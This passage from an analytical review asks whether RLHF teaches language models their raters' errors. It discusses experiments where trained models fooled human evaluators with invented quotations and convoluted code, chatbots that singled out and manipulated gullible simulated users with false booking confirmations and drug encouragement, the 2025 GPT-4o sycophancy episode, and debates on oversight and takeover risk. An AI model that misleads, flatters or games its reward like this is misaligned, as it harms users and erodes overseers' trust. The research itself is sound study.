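For QuALITY, 35 evaluators had three minutes for each argument and could consult the passage. They were native English speakers, including teachers, writers and editors. For APPS, 10 evaluators had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Most were students of computer science or electronic engineering with Python experience. Wen and colleagues had hired 45 people for QuALITY and 20 for APPS but dropped those who did badly in a practice round, including some who agreed with whatever the model argued.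 The evaluators didn't know whether an output came from the original model or the trained one. Their verdicts were not used in training, so they were not raters in the sense of item 20.

After training, the evaluators approved more of the outputs, but no more of the outputs were correct. In the QuALITY run with the general reward model, correctness went from about 52% to about 50%. The clearest change was in the false positive rate, the share of incorrect outputs that evaluators accept.

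| Task and training reward | False positive rate before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The starting figures for QuALITY differ because Wen and colleagues chose each sample of questions partly by whether the original and trained models were both right or both wrong. The evaluators' overall error rate, which also counts correct outputs they failed to recognize, rose from 40.8% to 48.2% with the general reward model and from 31.3% to 45.7% on APPS. With the task-specific reward model it reached 58.5%, higher than the 50% expected from random guessing.

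The error rate rose for 71% of evaluators in the task-specific QuALITY run, 76% in the general QuALITY run and 90% on APPS, so the average increases were not produced by a few unusually gullible people. The APPS figure represents nine people out of ten, and the result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049, against 0.003 for both QuALITY runs). The QuALITY evaluators used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. The programmers took slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness doesn't explain the increase in errors either.

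After training, the models' wrong answers were harder to recognize. On QuALITY, both the original and the trained model invented evidence, but the original's inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. On a question about the effects of redirecting funds to open-access journals, the trained model argued for the wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator agreed, citing the statistics as the reason. The original model sometimes started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, while the trained model's arguments were more coherent and their flaws in reasoning subtler.

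On APPS, the trained model wrote programs with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators found them hard to read and had to rely on running tests. It also wrote fewer of the lines people check first, such as those that can index past the end of a list. On one problem, both the original and the trained model wrote incorrect programs. The original model's program passed 58.1% of the benchmark's tests, and its structure was clear enough for evaluators to spot a missing condition. The trained model's program passed only 32.6%, but it was so convoluted that evaluators relied on three tests of their own, all of which it passed.

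Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict the tests that people write. A simpler explanation doesn't require the model to have learned anything about people. The reward came from the two easiest tests for each problem, and a person with ten minutes will also write easy tests, so a program that passes one set will tend to pass the other.

As a control, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with an ideal reward, given only when the answer was correct or the program passed every test, and had people judge 160 of the questions again. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate went up much less than in the original training. On QuALITY the arguments became unconvincing, because the reward did not depend on the argument, and evaluators often said they were unsure. So whether reinforcement learning makes outputs misleading depends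 on what the reward leaves out.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Earlier researchers had used probes to detect "sleeper agents", models that developers deliberately train to misbehave on a signal, with near-perfect accuracy. A similar probe did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' trained model. They conclude that deliberately planted deception is a poor proxy for misleading behaviour that training produces by accident. Alternatively, the probe may have had little to detect, because a model can write a faulty program without representing the fault, whereas a sleeper agent must represent in some form that it is misbehaving. The remedies in *Eliciting latent knowledge* all depend on the model having knowledge that its raters lack, which it may not have in cases like this.

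### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) set out to build on this experiment but came to dispute it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* When they reran the QuALITY training with the general reward model, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the published results. But their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B in 88.5% of cases, before any reinforcement learning.

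They traced this to the code. The training program cut each story off at 482 tokens (word fragments), or perhaps 360 words. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o both versions of each story, and it judged that for 88.6% of the stories in the training set, the short version no longer contained enough to settle the question. The reward models saw the question, the two answers and the argument, but no part of the story. They couldn't check the argument against anything, so they could only score how plausible it sounded. A language model that can't tell which answer is right can gain little reward except by sounding plausible.

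Chandna and colleagues then fixed the set-up. They gave both models the full story. Llama 2, the original language model, could not process texts that long, so they replaced it with the newer Llama 3.1. They also had the language model reason before answering instead of afterwards, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased.

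In another run, they kept the new model and instructions but went back to the shortened stories and the blind reward model. The outcomes compare as follows.

| Model and instructions | Shortened stories, reward model sees none | Full stories for both |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original | Reward rises, accuracy falls slightly | Not run |
| Llama 3.1, revised | No fall in accuracy, which stays near chance | Accuracy rises from 49% to 72% |

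Chandna and colleagues write that the reward hacking, by which they mean reward rising while accuracy falls, was "entirely due" to the missing stories, but their runs do not establish this. With Llama 3.1, accuracy did not fall even when the stories were missing, so the missing stories were not enough to cause the fall, and nobody has tried Llama 2 with complete stories. The runs do show that a newer model and different instructions were enough to remove the published pattern, and that access to the story makes a very large difference to what the model learns.

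The revised instructions also identified which quotations matched the story word for word and directed the reward model not to rely on the rest. Invented quotations were one of the main tactics Wen and colleagues had found, so the repaired experiment removed a handicap but also gave the reward model a defence that ordinary raters of chatbot answers seldom have.

Wen's control run seems to conflict with the part of the criticism that says the shortened stories made correct answers impossible to learn, because training with the ideal reward improved correctness on QuALITY. Perhaps some answers can be guessed from the wording of the question, or the remaining 11% or so of stories were enough to learn from. Either way, the model could have become somewhat more accurate, but the flawed reward did not favor greater accuracy.

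The re-examination covered only one of the three settings, on a small academic budget, and did not repeat the human study, as its authors acknowledge. They argue that a model has to fool its reward model before it can fool people, so once the first effect disappears, the second should too. This is plausible but not certain, because the false positive rate covers only wrong answers, and a model can get more answers right while its remaining mistakes become more convincing.

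Even that outcome would probably be an improvement for users. In the original figures for the general reward model, wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from about 22% of all answers before training (48% were wrong, and evaluators accepted 46.7% of those) to about 35% afterwards. In the repaired run, 28% of answers were wrong. If people accepted 70.2% of those, accepted wrong answers would make up about 20% of all answers, slightly less than before training.

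### What survives of each task

In a reply published with the re-examination, Wen and colleagues stand by their claim. They say they designed the reward to be flawed because they wanted to study what happens when supervision is faulty, and that they neither prompted the model to deceive nor rewarded it for deceiving people. They add that popular training software commonly cuts long texts short, and that raters with limited time cannot check a long article either. Chandna and colleagues object that the published paper mentions none of this and presents the set-up as a standard RLHF pipeline. They also point out that judges who couldn't read the story had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations, in the earlier debate experiments that Wen and colleagues cite as a precedent.

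Chandna and colleagues have the better case on whether the set-up was standard, since a developer who found that the reward model had never received the text in question would call it a bug. But the reply is somewhat persuasive as a description of real rating work, because a rater who never opens the linked article is in much the same position as the blind reward model. Lang and colleagues' theory predicts that training will then reward whatever looks right to someone who can't see the evidence.

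For QuALITY, then, the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading loses most of its support. The human measurements still stand, and neither side stresses that the evaluators had the story in front of them while the reward model did not. Training had shaped the arguments to score well with a reward model that couldn't see the story, yet they also worked on people who had three minutes to consult it. A faulty reward can therefore teach a model to exploit human weaknesses even if no human rating ever rewarded doing so. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the version with the task-specific reward model, but that reward model also lacked the story, so the same doubt applies.

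The APPS result is more reliable. The experiment's code did cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and it limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have pushed the model towards dense code that people find hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this experiment, but they write that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults accounted for most of the effect. The result's weakness as evidence for item 20 is that no person's judgement entered the training reward, which came from two easy tests, so this isn't a case of a model learning its raters' errors. The experiment does show that a model trained on incomplete automatic checks can produce faulty work that gets past human reviewers, which matters a lot because developers now train on automatic checks wherever they can.

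### Training directly on users' approval

Chandna and colleagues say that, in theory, optimizing for human feedback clearly creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has also happened in products, but only where companies trained on feedback from users rather than ratings from paid annotators. Carroll had already studied training on user feedback with Marcus Williams and others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), they trained chatbots on the approval of simulated users.

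Other language models played the users in four kinds of conversation: emotional support, booking travel, advice on risky actions, and politics. After a conversation, the simulated user rated its satisfaction, and training made well-rated behaviour more likely. The training method, Kahneman–Tversky optimization, learns directly from labels of good or bad, without a separate reward model. The starting models were small open models that had already had safety training.

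Harmful behaviour appeared reliably. The travel assistant told users that a booking had succeeded when the system had returned an error. The support chatbot told people whatever they seemed to want to hear, and in one conversation it urged a recovering addict to take a little methamphetamine to get through the week. In the political conversations, the model learned to echo and reinforce the user's opinions.

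Williams and colleagues then made most of the simulated users reject such behaviour. Even when only 2% of users were gullible enough to reward it, the model learned to recognize them from the conversation and manipulate them, while behaving properly with everyone else.

The formula for the optimum in RLHF suggests why a small minority is enough. It applies to each prompt separately, so disapproval from one kind of user does not reduce the reward for flattering another kind, provided that the model can tell them apart. Rarity mainly slows learning, because the model is trained on fewer conversations with the minority. It also makes the behaviour hard to detect. A developer who read 50 random conversations would have about a 36% chance of seeing no gullible user at all.

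Williams and colleagues tested two safeguards separately: mixing ordinary safety training into each round, and having another language model remove conversations it judged harmful before the chatbot trained on them. Each helped in some settings and backfired in others, sometimes leaving subtler manipulation than before. A filter like the second safeguard removes the harmful conversations it detects, and training then reinforces the ones it misses. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also did not reliably flag the trained models.

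The researchers wrote the simulated users and decided that some would reward a false booking confirmation or encouragement to take drugs, so the model found weaknesses they had put there. The experiment doesn't show how many real people would reward such answers, or how clearly their messages would give them away. A real traveller might also rate the assistant well at the end of the chat, then change their mind on reaching the airport without a ticket. Still, nobody told the model which users were gullible or what would work on them, and it learned both from the ratings. The assumption that some users reward bad answers is also hard to dismiss, since OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o in 2025 after users' thumbs-up ratings had helped make it sycophantic.

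*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a milder version of the same pattern. It compared a model before and after RLHF and counted four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unverified claims, and paltering, which means using literally true statements to mislead. After training, more than 80% of responses got the top rating of 5, which the paper gives as a 48% increase. All four kinds became much more common on a benchmark called Marketplace. The increases were smaller on questions designed to test political neutrality, at around 9.8% for weasel words, 6.1% for empty rhetoric and about 4% for each of the other two.

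These figures show that approval and misleading language can rise together under RLHF. They are weaker evidence that the misleading language caused the approval, because training changes many things about an answer at once, and the evaluators may have liked the extra detail or the friendlier tone. The counts also describe only wording and don't measure whether anyone formed a false belief, which Wen and colleagues' false positive rate did.

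Results from any of these experiments are hard to extrapolate to current systems. The Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models that Wen, Chandna and their colleagues used have 7 and 8 billion parameters and are weak by the standards of 2026. A more capable model would find the right answer more often and would then be rewarded for honesty, which may be part of why Llama 3.1 behaved better than Llama 2 even without the stories. It would also write more persuasive arguments for wrong answers on the questions it still could not solve. Which effect is larger probably depends on how difficult the task is for the model and for its raters, and nobody has systematically varied that difficulty with real evaluators.

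### Isolating the raters' share of the error

None of these experiments fully separates the harm done by raters' errors from the harm done by a poor fit to their ratings. The design used by Williams and colleagues comes closest. They trained their model directly on users' verdicts, with no reward model in between, so it exploited the gap between the rater reward and the intended one, not a fitting error. But these users were language models instructed to be gullible. Wen and colleagues measured real people's errors against an answer key, but trained on rewards that had flaws of their own. In the grasping hand experiment, real raters made the error and training exploited it, but nobody measured the error or its exploitation.

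Sharma and colleagues' selection test with the Claude 2 reward model leaves the same question open, because they could not say how many of the model's wrong choices the raters would have endorsed.

A cleaner experiment would have the same group of people rate the model's latest answers throughout training, so that the fitted reward stayed close to what they thought. The researchers would hold back an answer key and train a second copy of the model on it. If ratings rose while correctness fell in the first copy only, the raters' errors would be the most likely cause. The experiment would not be especially expensive. The repaired QuALITY run used 30,000 training episodes. If each episode produced one answer and a person spent three minutes rating it, the rating would take 1,500 hours, which is less than one person's working year.

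## Deployed systems trained on user approval

In April 2025 OpenAI trained GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, partly on users' approval and released the result to about 500 million weekly users. The model became noticeably more sycophantic. This was not a controlled experiment, since it had no answer key and no second copy of the model for comparison, but the approval came from real people.

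### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI published two accounts. In the shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admits that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". The fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training. OpenAI first fine-tunes a model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals at once, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour (the Model Spec), and whether users like it.

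The April update combined changes to user feedback, data freshness and memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the clicks probably amplified the increase in sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

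OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style than about sycophancy, and OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because it gave more weight to the favourable test results than to the testers' unease.

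The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty model was in public use for roughly five days.

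### A learned error and a quick correction

The episode fits the first three premises of Yudkowsky's argument fairly well. Users favoured agreeable answers, OpenAI included their approval in the reward, and the model became more agreeable than OpenAI wanted. Users in the trial seem to have liked the new answers, which suggests that the fault lay at least partly in what users approved of, not just in how poorly the reward model predicted their approval. This evidence is not conclusive, because the update contained other changes that people may have liked for good reasons.

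The trial's measures included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so the trial shared a bias with the reward it was supposed to check. That bias then influenced the decision to launch, when OpenAI gave users' approval more weight than its testers' judgement.

Yet OpenAI noticed the error and reversed it within days, as people who expect repeated correction to work would predict. It had an explicit written standard against sycophancy in its Model Spec, and testers whose opinions didn't depend on users' clicks. Some of the evidence against the model also came from user feedback, which OpenAI monitored over the weekend along with other signals. Afterwards the company added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to delaying launches over behaviour problems, even when user trials look good.

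This correction was easy because OpenAI still had the earlier model, the flattery was obvious in ordinary conversation, and the new model did not prevent the company from withdrawing it. Yudkowsky's fourth premise is about systems for which none of this is true, so a flattering chatbot is poor evidence for or against the premise.

The two accounts do not establish what caused the change. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and reports no run in which it removed only the thumbs signal. It does not state how much weight the signal had or identify the primary reward signal, which could have come from paid annotators, an AI judge or both. The accounts also differ slightly about what was new. The shorter one describes thumbs feedback as part of how OpenAI normally teaches its models, while the fuller one describes a reward based on that feedback as new in this update. Both can be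 true if OpenAI had previously used the feedback in another way.

### Whether people prefer to be flattered

Researchers have since measured the preference that OpenAI suspected. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments, with 2,405 participants, that compared reactions to sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers about personal conflicts. In one experiment, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. On seven-point scales, those who got the sycophantic version rated its answers 0.46 points higher and their likelihood of using it again 0.61 points higher. They also trusted it more. They came away 1.03 points more convinced that they were in the right and 0.49 points less willing to apologize or make amends.

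However, the comparison exaggerates the appeal of flattery. According to a preprint of the same work by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the researchers instructed the non-sycophantic version to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". A preference for the friendly version over this one doesn't show that people would prefer it to a fair answer. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that people often took neutral replies as quiet approval.

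Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, included a neutral chatbot that presented several perspectives without taking sides. They asked 500 people to talk to sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, all unlabelled, and choose one to continue with. People chose the sycophantic chatbot 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one tended to say that it gave the most objective advice. In a separate study of 391 people, the sycophantic version scored 0.73 standard deviations above the neutral one on validation and recognition, but no better on practical advice.

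The neutral comparison also weakens the evidence for one reported harm. In a study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person in a conflict more than a conversation with a neutral one did. Over three weeks, though, people who used the sycophantic version reported slightly less satisfaction with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

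Whether approval keeps rising as a model becomes more sycophantic matters for training. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used four system prompts to create four versions of GPT-5.4-mini and randomly assigned each participant to one of them. 200 people discussed policy questions with the model, and another 198 got feedback on emails they had written. Participants found the version told to put accuracy first less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. But the two versions told to be sycophantic did not get significantly higher ratings than the one with no special instructions.

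When a simulated user repeatedly pressured the models on factual questions, the accuracy-first version was 81.9% accurate, the ordinary model 59.6% and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. Users penalized the most accurate version in their ratings but did not clearly reward flattery beyond the ordinary level. If that holds generally, training on approval would discourage corrections without pushing a model towards ever more extreme agreement. However, each study had only about 50 people per version, so Naveed and Fain could easily have missed a small advantage for the sycophantic versions, and strong optimization can exploit a small advantage.

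Liking a comforting answer is a mistake only if the user takes it for an impartial verdict. Cheng and colleagues found signs of this mistake. Participants often described the sycophantic model as "objective" or "fair", and according to the preprint they did so about as often as people who had talked to the disapproving model. For *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Steve Rathje and others ran three experiments on political conversations, with 3,285 participants. PsyPost reports that they write of people's "blindness to sycophantic AI". *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) shows that some users do notice. About 1.3% of the online discussions it analysed described a loss of trust, because praise carries no information if ChatGPT gives it to any position, while other users welcomed the support.

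### Paid annotators and users

Most of the earlier evidence on raters concerns paid annotators, who follow the developer's instructions when choosing between answers to someone else's prompt. A user who clicks thumbs-up has usually written the prompt, has a personal stake in the answer, sees only that answer and follows no instructions. A developer can tell annotators to check facts and reward polite corrections, but with users it can only decide how to interpret their clicks.

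Users know things that annotators don't, such as whether the code ran or the advice suited their situation. A thumbs-down from a user therefore usually means that something went wrong, which is why OpenAI found this feedback useful.

Most users never rate answers, and this can bias the totals even if nobody misjudges anything. Suppose that flattering and blunt answers satisfy equally many people, but satisfied users click thumbs-up on 5% of the flattering answers and 2% of the blunt ones. Counting clicks would then make flattery look two and a half times as popular. Paid annotators rate every answer they receive, so their ratings avoid this bias.

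The evidence is mixed on whether users are more biased than other raters, as seems natural to expect when the flattery is about them. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' datasets, voters on Chatbot Arena, who write their own prompts, rewarded agreement with mistaken users much more than the crowdworkers behind hh-rlhf did. But in two of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people who only read about a stranger's conflict rated the sycophantic answer 0.64 and 0.90 points higher, against 0.46 for people who discussed their own. These readers, though, had to imagine that they were the person in the story, which annotators normally don't do, and they judged one written reply instead of a conversation. Cheng and colleagues also recruited and paid all their participants, so even the live conversations leave out the self-selection behind real users' clicks.

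A model trained on user feedback can also learn which users to flatter. In a study by Williams and colleagues, chatbots learned to manipulate the 2% of users who were gullible. Findings about paid annotators cannot rule this out, because the annotators may include nobody like those users.

### Sycophancy in the models of 2026

Newer models seem to resist pressure better. In *Conduct Under Pressure*, Parikh (2026) sent the same four-turn conversations to 60 models from 13 companies. In one, a user who teaches maths insists with growing contempt that 5 × 9 is 54. In another, the user wants a doctor's note for a sick day they did not take. Models with higher scores on a public capability index were less likely to give up the correct position at any turn, with a rank correlation of −0.64 (−1 would be a perfect inverse ordering). In September 2026, Parikh ran six new conversations on a panel that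 included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol and found a similar correlation of −0.69.

Sycophancy has not disappeared, though. On the new conversations, the models folded 34% of the time: 7% for Anthropic's models, 12% for xAI's, 38% for OpenAI's, 44% for Google's and 58% for Meta's. These percentages depend on Parikh's view of what a model should have done. In one case, a user plans to leave nursing school in the last semester to run an online shop, and most current models warn twice and then apologize for warning. Parikh counts this as folding but concedes that many readers will find it reasonable.

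Results on other tests vary widely. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) measured how often pressure from a user corrupted the reasoning of five models that handle both images and text. When the user simply stated a wrong answer, the rate was 31% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview and 79% for GPT-5.4-mini. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more prone to "wet blanket" replies that are too discouraging or moralizing. One would expect this fault in a model that had been overcorrected for sycophancy.

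Most of these measurements may not describe what users see. Parikh tested the models through APIs, without the instructions and features that companies add to their chat products. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found large differences between API and chat-product results. In the chat product, ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o and reinforced delusions less, though even updated models did so to a substantial degree.

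### People, automatic checks and AI judges

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested whether sycophancy rises when developers train on preferences, as it should if it comes mainly from human ratings. It used three small models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. After training on sample answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after preference training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

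Two of the models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, then went through reinforcement learning with automatic checks. The table gives sycophancy scores in per cent.

| Model and test | After sample answers | After preferences | After automatic checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, gives up correct answers | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| OLMo 3, agrees with stated opinions | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| OLMo 3, social sycophancy | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
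| Tülu 3, gives up correct answers | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Tülu 3, agrees with stated opinions | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Tülu 3, social sycophancy | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

The largest rise in the table, 11.7 points, came during OLMo 3's training on automatic checks, which involves no rater. Replacing human raters with automatic checks therefore does not guarantee a less sycophantic model, though one rise in one model does not show that such checks generally cause sycophancy.

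These results are evidence against the claim that raters' taste for flattery explains most sycophancy, but they don't rule out human ratings as a cause. None of the three models was trained with a reward based on users' clicks like the one in the GPT-4o update. Developers also often take sample answers from existing models shaped partly by earlier ratings, so errors in those ratings can pass to a new model. OpenAI's description of its sample answers leaves this possible, although Yang and colleagues did not check whether it happened.

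It is harder to establish how much the training of commercial models in 2026 still depends on people. The recipes for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 combine preferences with automatic checks, but larger companies may train their models differently. OpenAI's accounts of the 2025 update list the kinds of reward signal, but not their weights or how many came from human ratings. Even with full disclosure, people could disagree about what to count, because a reward model trained on a few thousand human comparisons can score millions of answers.

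Using AI judges doesn't necessarily remove human errors. A general language model that scores answers under written instructions may have learned those errors from the text and ratings it was trained on. A model that flatters its own users may still recognize flattery in another model's answers, so its sycophancy in conversation isn't enough to determine how well it judges.

Parikh's study is somewhat encouraging, because a careful written standard made its AI coders more accurate. Six AI coders labelled whether models had folded, and their agreement with Parikh's own labels was 0.84 to 0.91, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With an earlier, less developed set of rules, the same coders reached only 0.68 to 0.81. Parikh tried a further revision but rejected it because it made the AI coders agree more with one another but no more with people.

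Few researchers make this comparison with people. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) repeats the concern that sycophancy studies typically rely on an automated judge that nobody has validated against human perception. Parikh's task was also easy to judge once the rules were clear, unlike a persuasive argument for a false claim. To find out whether AI judges inherit raters' errors on such arguments, researchers could show people and an AI judge the same convincing wrong answers to questions with known answers, and count how often the judge accepts the ones that fooled the people.

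## The argument that errors can be corrected round by round

When developers find that raters reward the wrong thing, they can change the instructions, the raters or the data, train again, and look for the next mistake. OpenAI did something like this when it withdrew its sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Item 20 of *AGI Ruin* describes a system that perfectly maximizes the ratings, including their errors. Developers who keep correcting the ratings may never build that system, so they can accept that models learn their raters' errors and still reject Yudkowsky's conclusion.

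Suppose developers discover that raters prefer confident wrong answers. They tell the raters to check every claim, discard the comparisons made without checking, and train a new model. The new model may learn to cite impressive sources that don't support its claims, so in the next round developers give the raters a tool that opens each source at the relevant passage. In the strongest version of the argument, developers use each model to help people judge the next one, so the help keeps improving and no model trains for long against a reward that no longer tracks the quality of its answers.

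### A reward that gets smarter with the model

Paul Christiano replied to Yudkowsky's list the month it appeared, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), and conceded a lot. He thinks there is probably no physically implemented reward function, of the kind used in training, that he would be happy for "an arbitrarily smart AI to optimize as hard as possible". That covers every kind of reward, not only biased ratings. He also agrees that because training data are imperfect, training will favour a model that predicts the process behind its losses.

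He is most optimistic about approaches that apply reinforcement learning only to a reward function that "gets smarter in parallel with the agent being trained". He also prefers an analogy with animal breeding to Yudkowsky's analogy with evolution, because breeders choose what they select for. He thinks that if people bred humans to be friendly and to accept correction, they would quite likely succeed across the current range of human behaviour. If the smartest of these friendly humans carefully ran the breeding programme at every stage, he thinks it would plausibly break down only far beyond current human abilities.

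Christiano accuses Yudkowsky of conflating two claims about the first "critical" try, the first time a misaligned system could kill everyone. He accepts that developers have to get alignment right on that try, but rejects the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures.

In item 3 of MIRI's list, Yudkowsky writes that developers can gather "all sorts of information beforehand" from weaker systems, so he doesn't make the rejected claim there. He denies only that they can learn from a sufficiently catastrophic error. Both men therefore accept that developers can learn something from early rounds, but disagree about how much of it will still apply to the system that matters.

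Christiano expects much of it to apply, because he doesn't think training has to cross a drastic shift from low to high intelligence. Developers can keep training as intelligence gradually increases, and he sees nothing in the foreseeable ways of building AI that would require a big leap. But he warns that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. They would therefore have to choose to correct errors repeatedly.

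### Oversight smarter than the model

*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (August 2022) collects eight team members' anonymous opinions on Yudkowsky's arguments. In one of the two comments on item 20, a member mostly agreed but called the item misleading, because "a major hope is to have your oversight process be smarter than the model". The overseers would still make systematic errors, but the model couldn't easily exploit them.

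The other person agreed with the literal statement but doubted that developers could build enough self-correction into "the most load-bearing parts of human feedback". Some ratings matter more than others. A later check can reveal that raters wrongly prefer long answers, but if raters misjudge whether the check itself worked, the process has no way left to correct them.

Neither comment addresses whether maximizing flawed ratings would be lethal. Some of the eight read the team's summary of item 20 instead of the original, and the summary included only the claim that raters make systematic errors. The team also noted that people often agreed with an argument as stated but disagreed about how much risk followed from it.

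Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, gave a fuller version of the optimistic view in an interview with Robert Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded in December 2025. Shah thinks catastrophic misalignment is plausible, but he knows of no argument that shows it to be the default outcome. He is optimistic partly because he expects people to see many of the problems in advance and act on them. For example, researchers can already work on the difficulty of overseeing a model and improve their methods by trying them.

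Shah also answered the kind of scenario Ajeya Cotra described, in which inaccurate feedback teaches a model to deceive. He agrees that this could easily happen. But he expects companies to train on tasks lasting a week or a month at most, so the natural prediction is a model that cheats for a high score over that period, not one with a long-term ambition to take over the world. He can't rule out that the first kind of model would turn into the second. If his prediction is right, raters' errors should produce a lot of small-scale cheating, which developers could find and correct.

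Shah accepts that iteration leaves at least one leap, when AI systems go from being too weak to take over to being strong enough. Developers' techniques have to keep working after that point, even on a system that can tell whether it has reached it and behaves well until then. He is not much reassured by the good behaviour of current models, because they are not yet capable enough to pose the problems that first worried him.

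### Five rounds of correction

Suppose a model can exploit ten of its raters' blind spots, and in each round developers have a 50% chance of finding and fixing each remaining one. After five rounds, each blind spot has a 1 in 32 chance of remaining. On average about 0.3 of the ten remain, and there is a 73% chance that none do. Under these assumptions, developers only need to keep running rounds, but modest changes to the assumptions give much worse results.

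| Change to the assumptions | Exploits left after five rounds | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0 |
| No rater can see one of the ten | 1.3 | 1 |
| Each retraining adds one new exploit | 2.25 | 2 |
| The chance of finding an exploit halves every round | 3.0 | 2.9 |

An exploit that no rater can see survives every round. New exploits are also a realistic worry. Shah told Wiblin that making a safety change to one part of how Google builds its Gemini models has unanticipated effects on other requirements. He added that the company can make only a few safety changes at a time, which limits the number of rounds. The last row describes evaluators who fall behind the model, finding half of the exploits in the first round and almost none after the third.

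The table does not show what an exploit does before anyone finds it. With a 50% chance of discovery in each round, an exploit stays in the model for two rounds on average. In laboratory testing, this only causes delay. But suppose the model is already in use, and each remaining exploit has a 1% chance per round of causing irreversible harm. The chance that at least one exploit causes such harm is then about 18%, even though the developers eventually remove all ten.

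The reply to item 20 therefore works only if evaluators can detect the errors, the errors do no irreversible harm first, and evaluators improve at least as fast as the models they judge.

### Which errors evaluators can detect

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) call a problem with RLHF tractable if better methodology could address it within RLHF, and fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer a form of RLHF.

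The problems that Casper and colleagues call tractable include careless mistakes, raters with harmful opinions, and raters who see only part of what happened. The simulated hand that only seemed to grasp its object is an example of the last. The problems they call fundamental include tasks that people judge badly even with full information and plenty of time, and outputs that mislead the people judging them. As an example of the first, they cite a study in which evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries.

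A systematic error can be tractable in this sense. Casper and colleagues point out that simple mistakes may be correlated across raters. For example, raters asked to select text that satisfies certain constraints may come to prefer evasive answers. A company could try to reduce this mistake by changing the instructions. Sycophancy is listed as both a tractable and a fundamental problem, because raters may have biases that a model panders to and may also be unable to tell when it is misleading them. Casper and colleagues call the distinction soft and think better practice can reduce even the fundamental problems.

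They do not use "fundamental" to mean unsolvable, and they recommend that developers avoid RLHF where it has these problems or compensate with other safety measures. Christiano's smarter reward might count as an alternative to RLHF, depending on how much of the judging people still do. Their classification is therefore a stronger objection to correcting ordinary ratings than to his proposal.

### Mistakes that survive review

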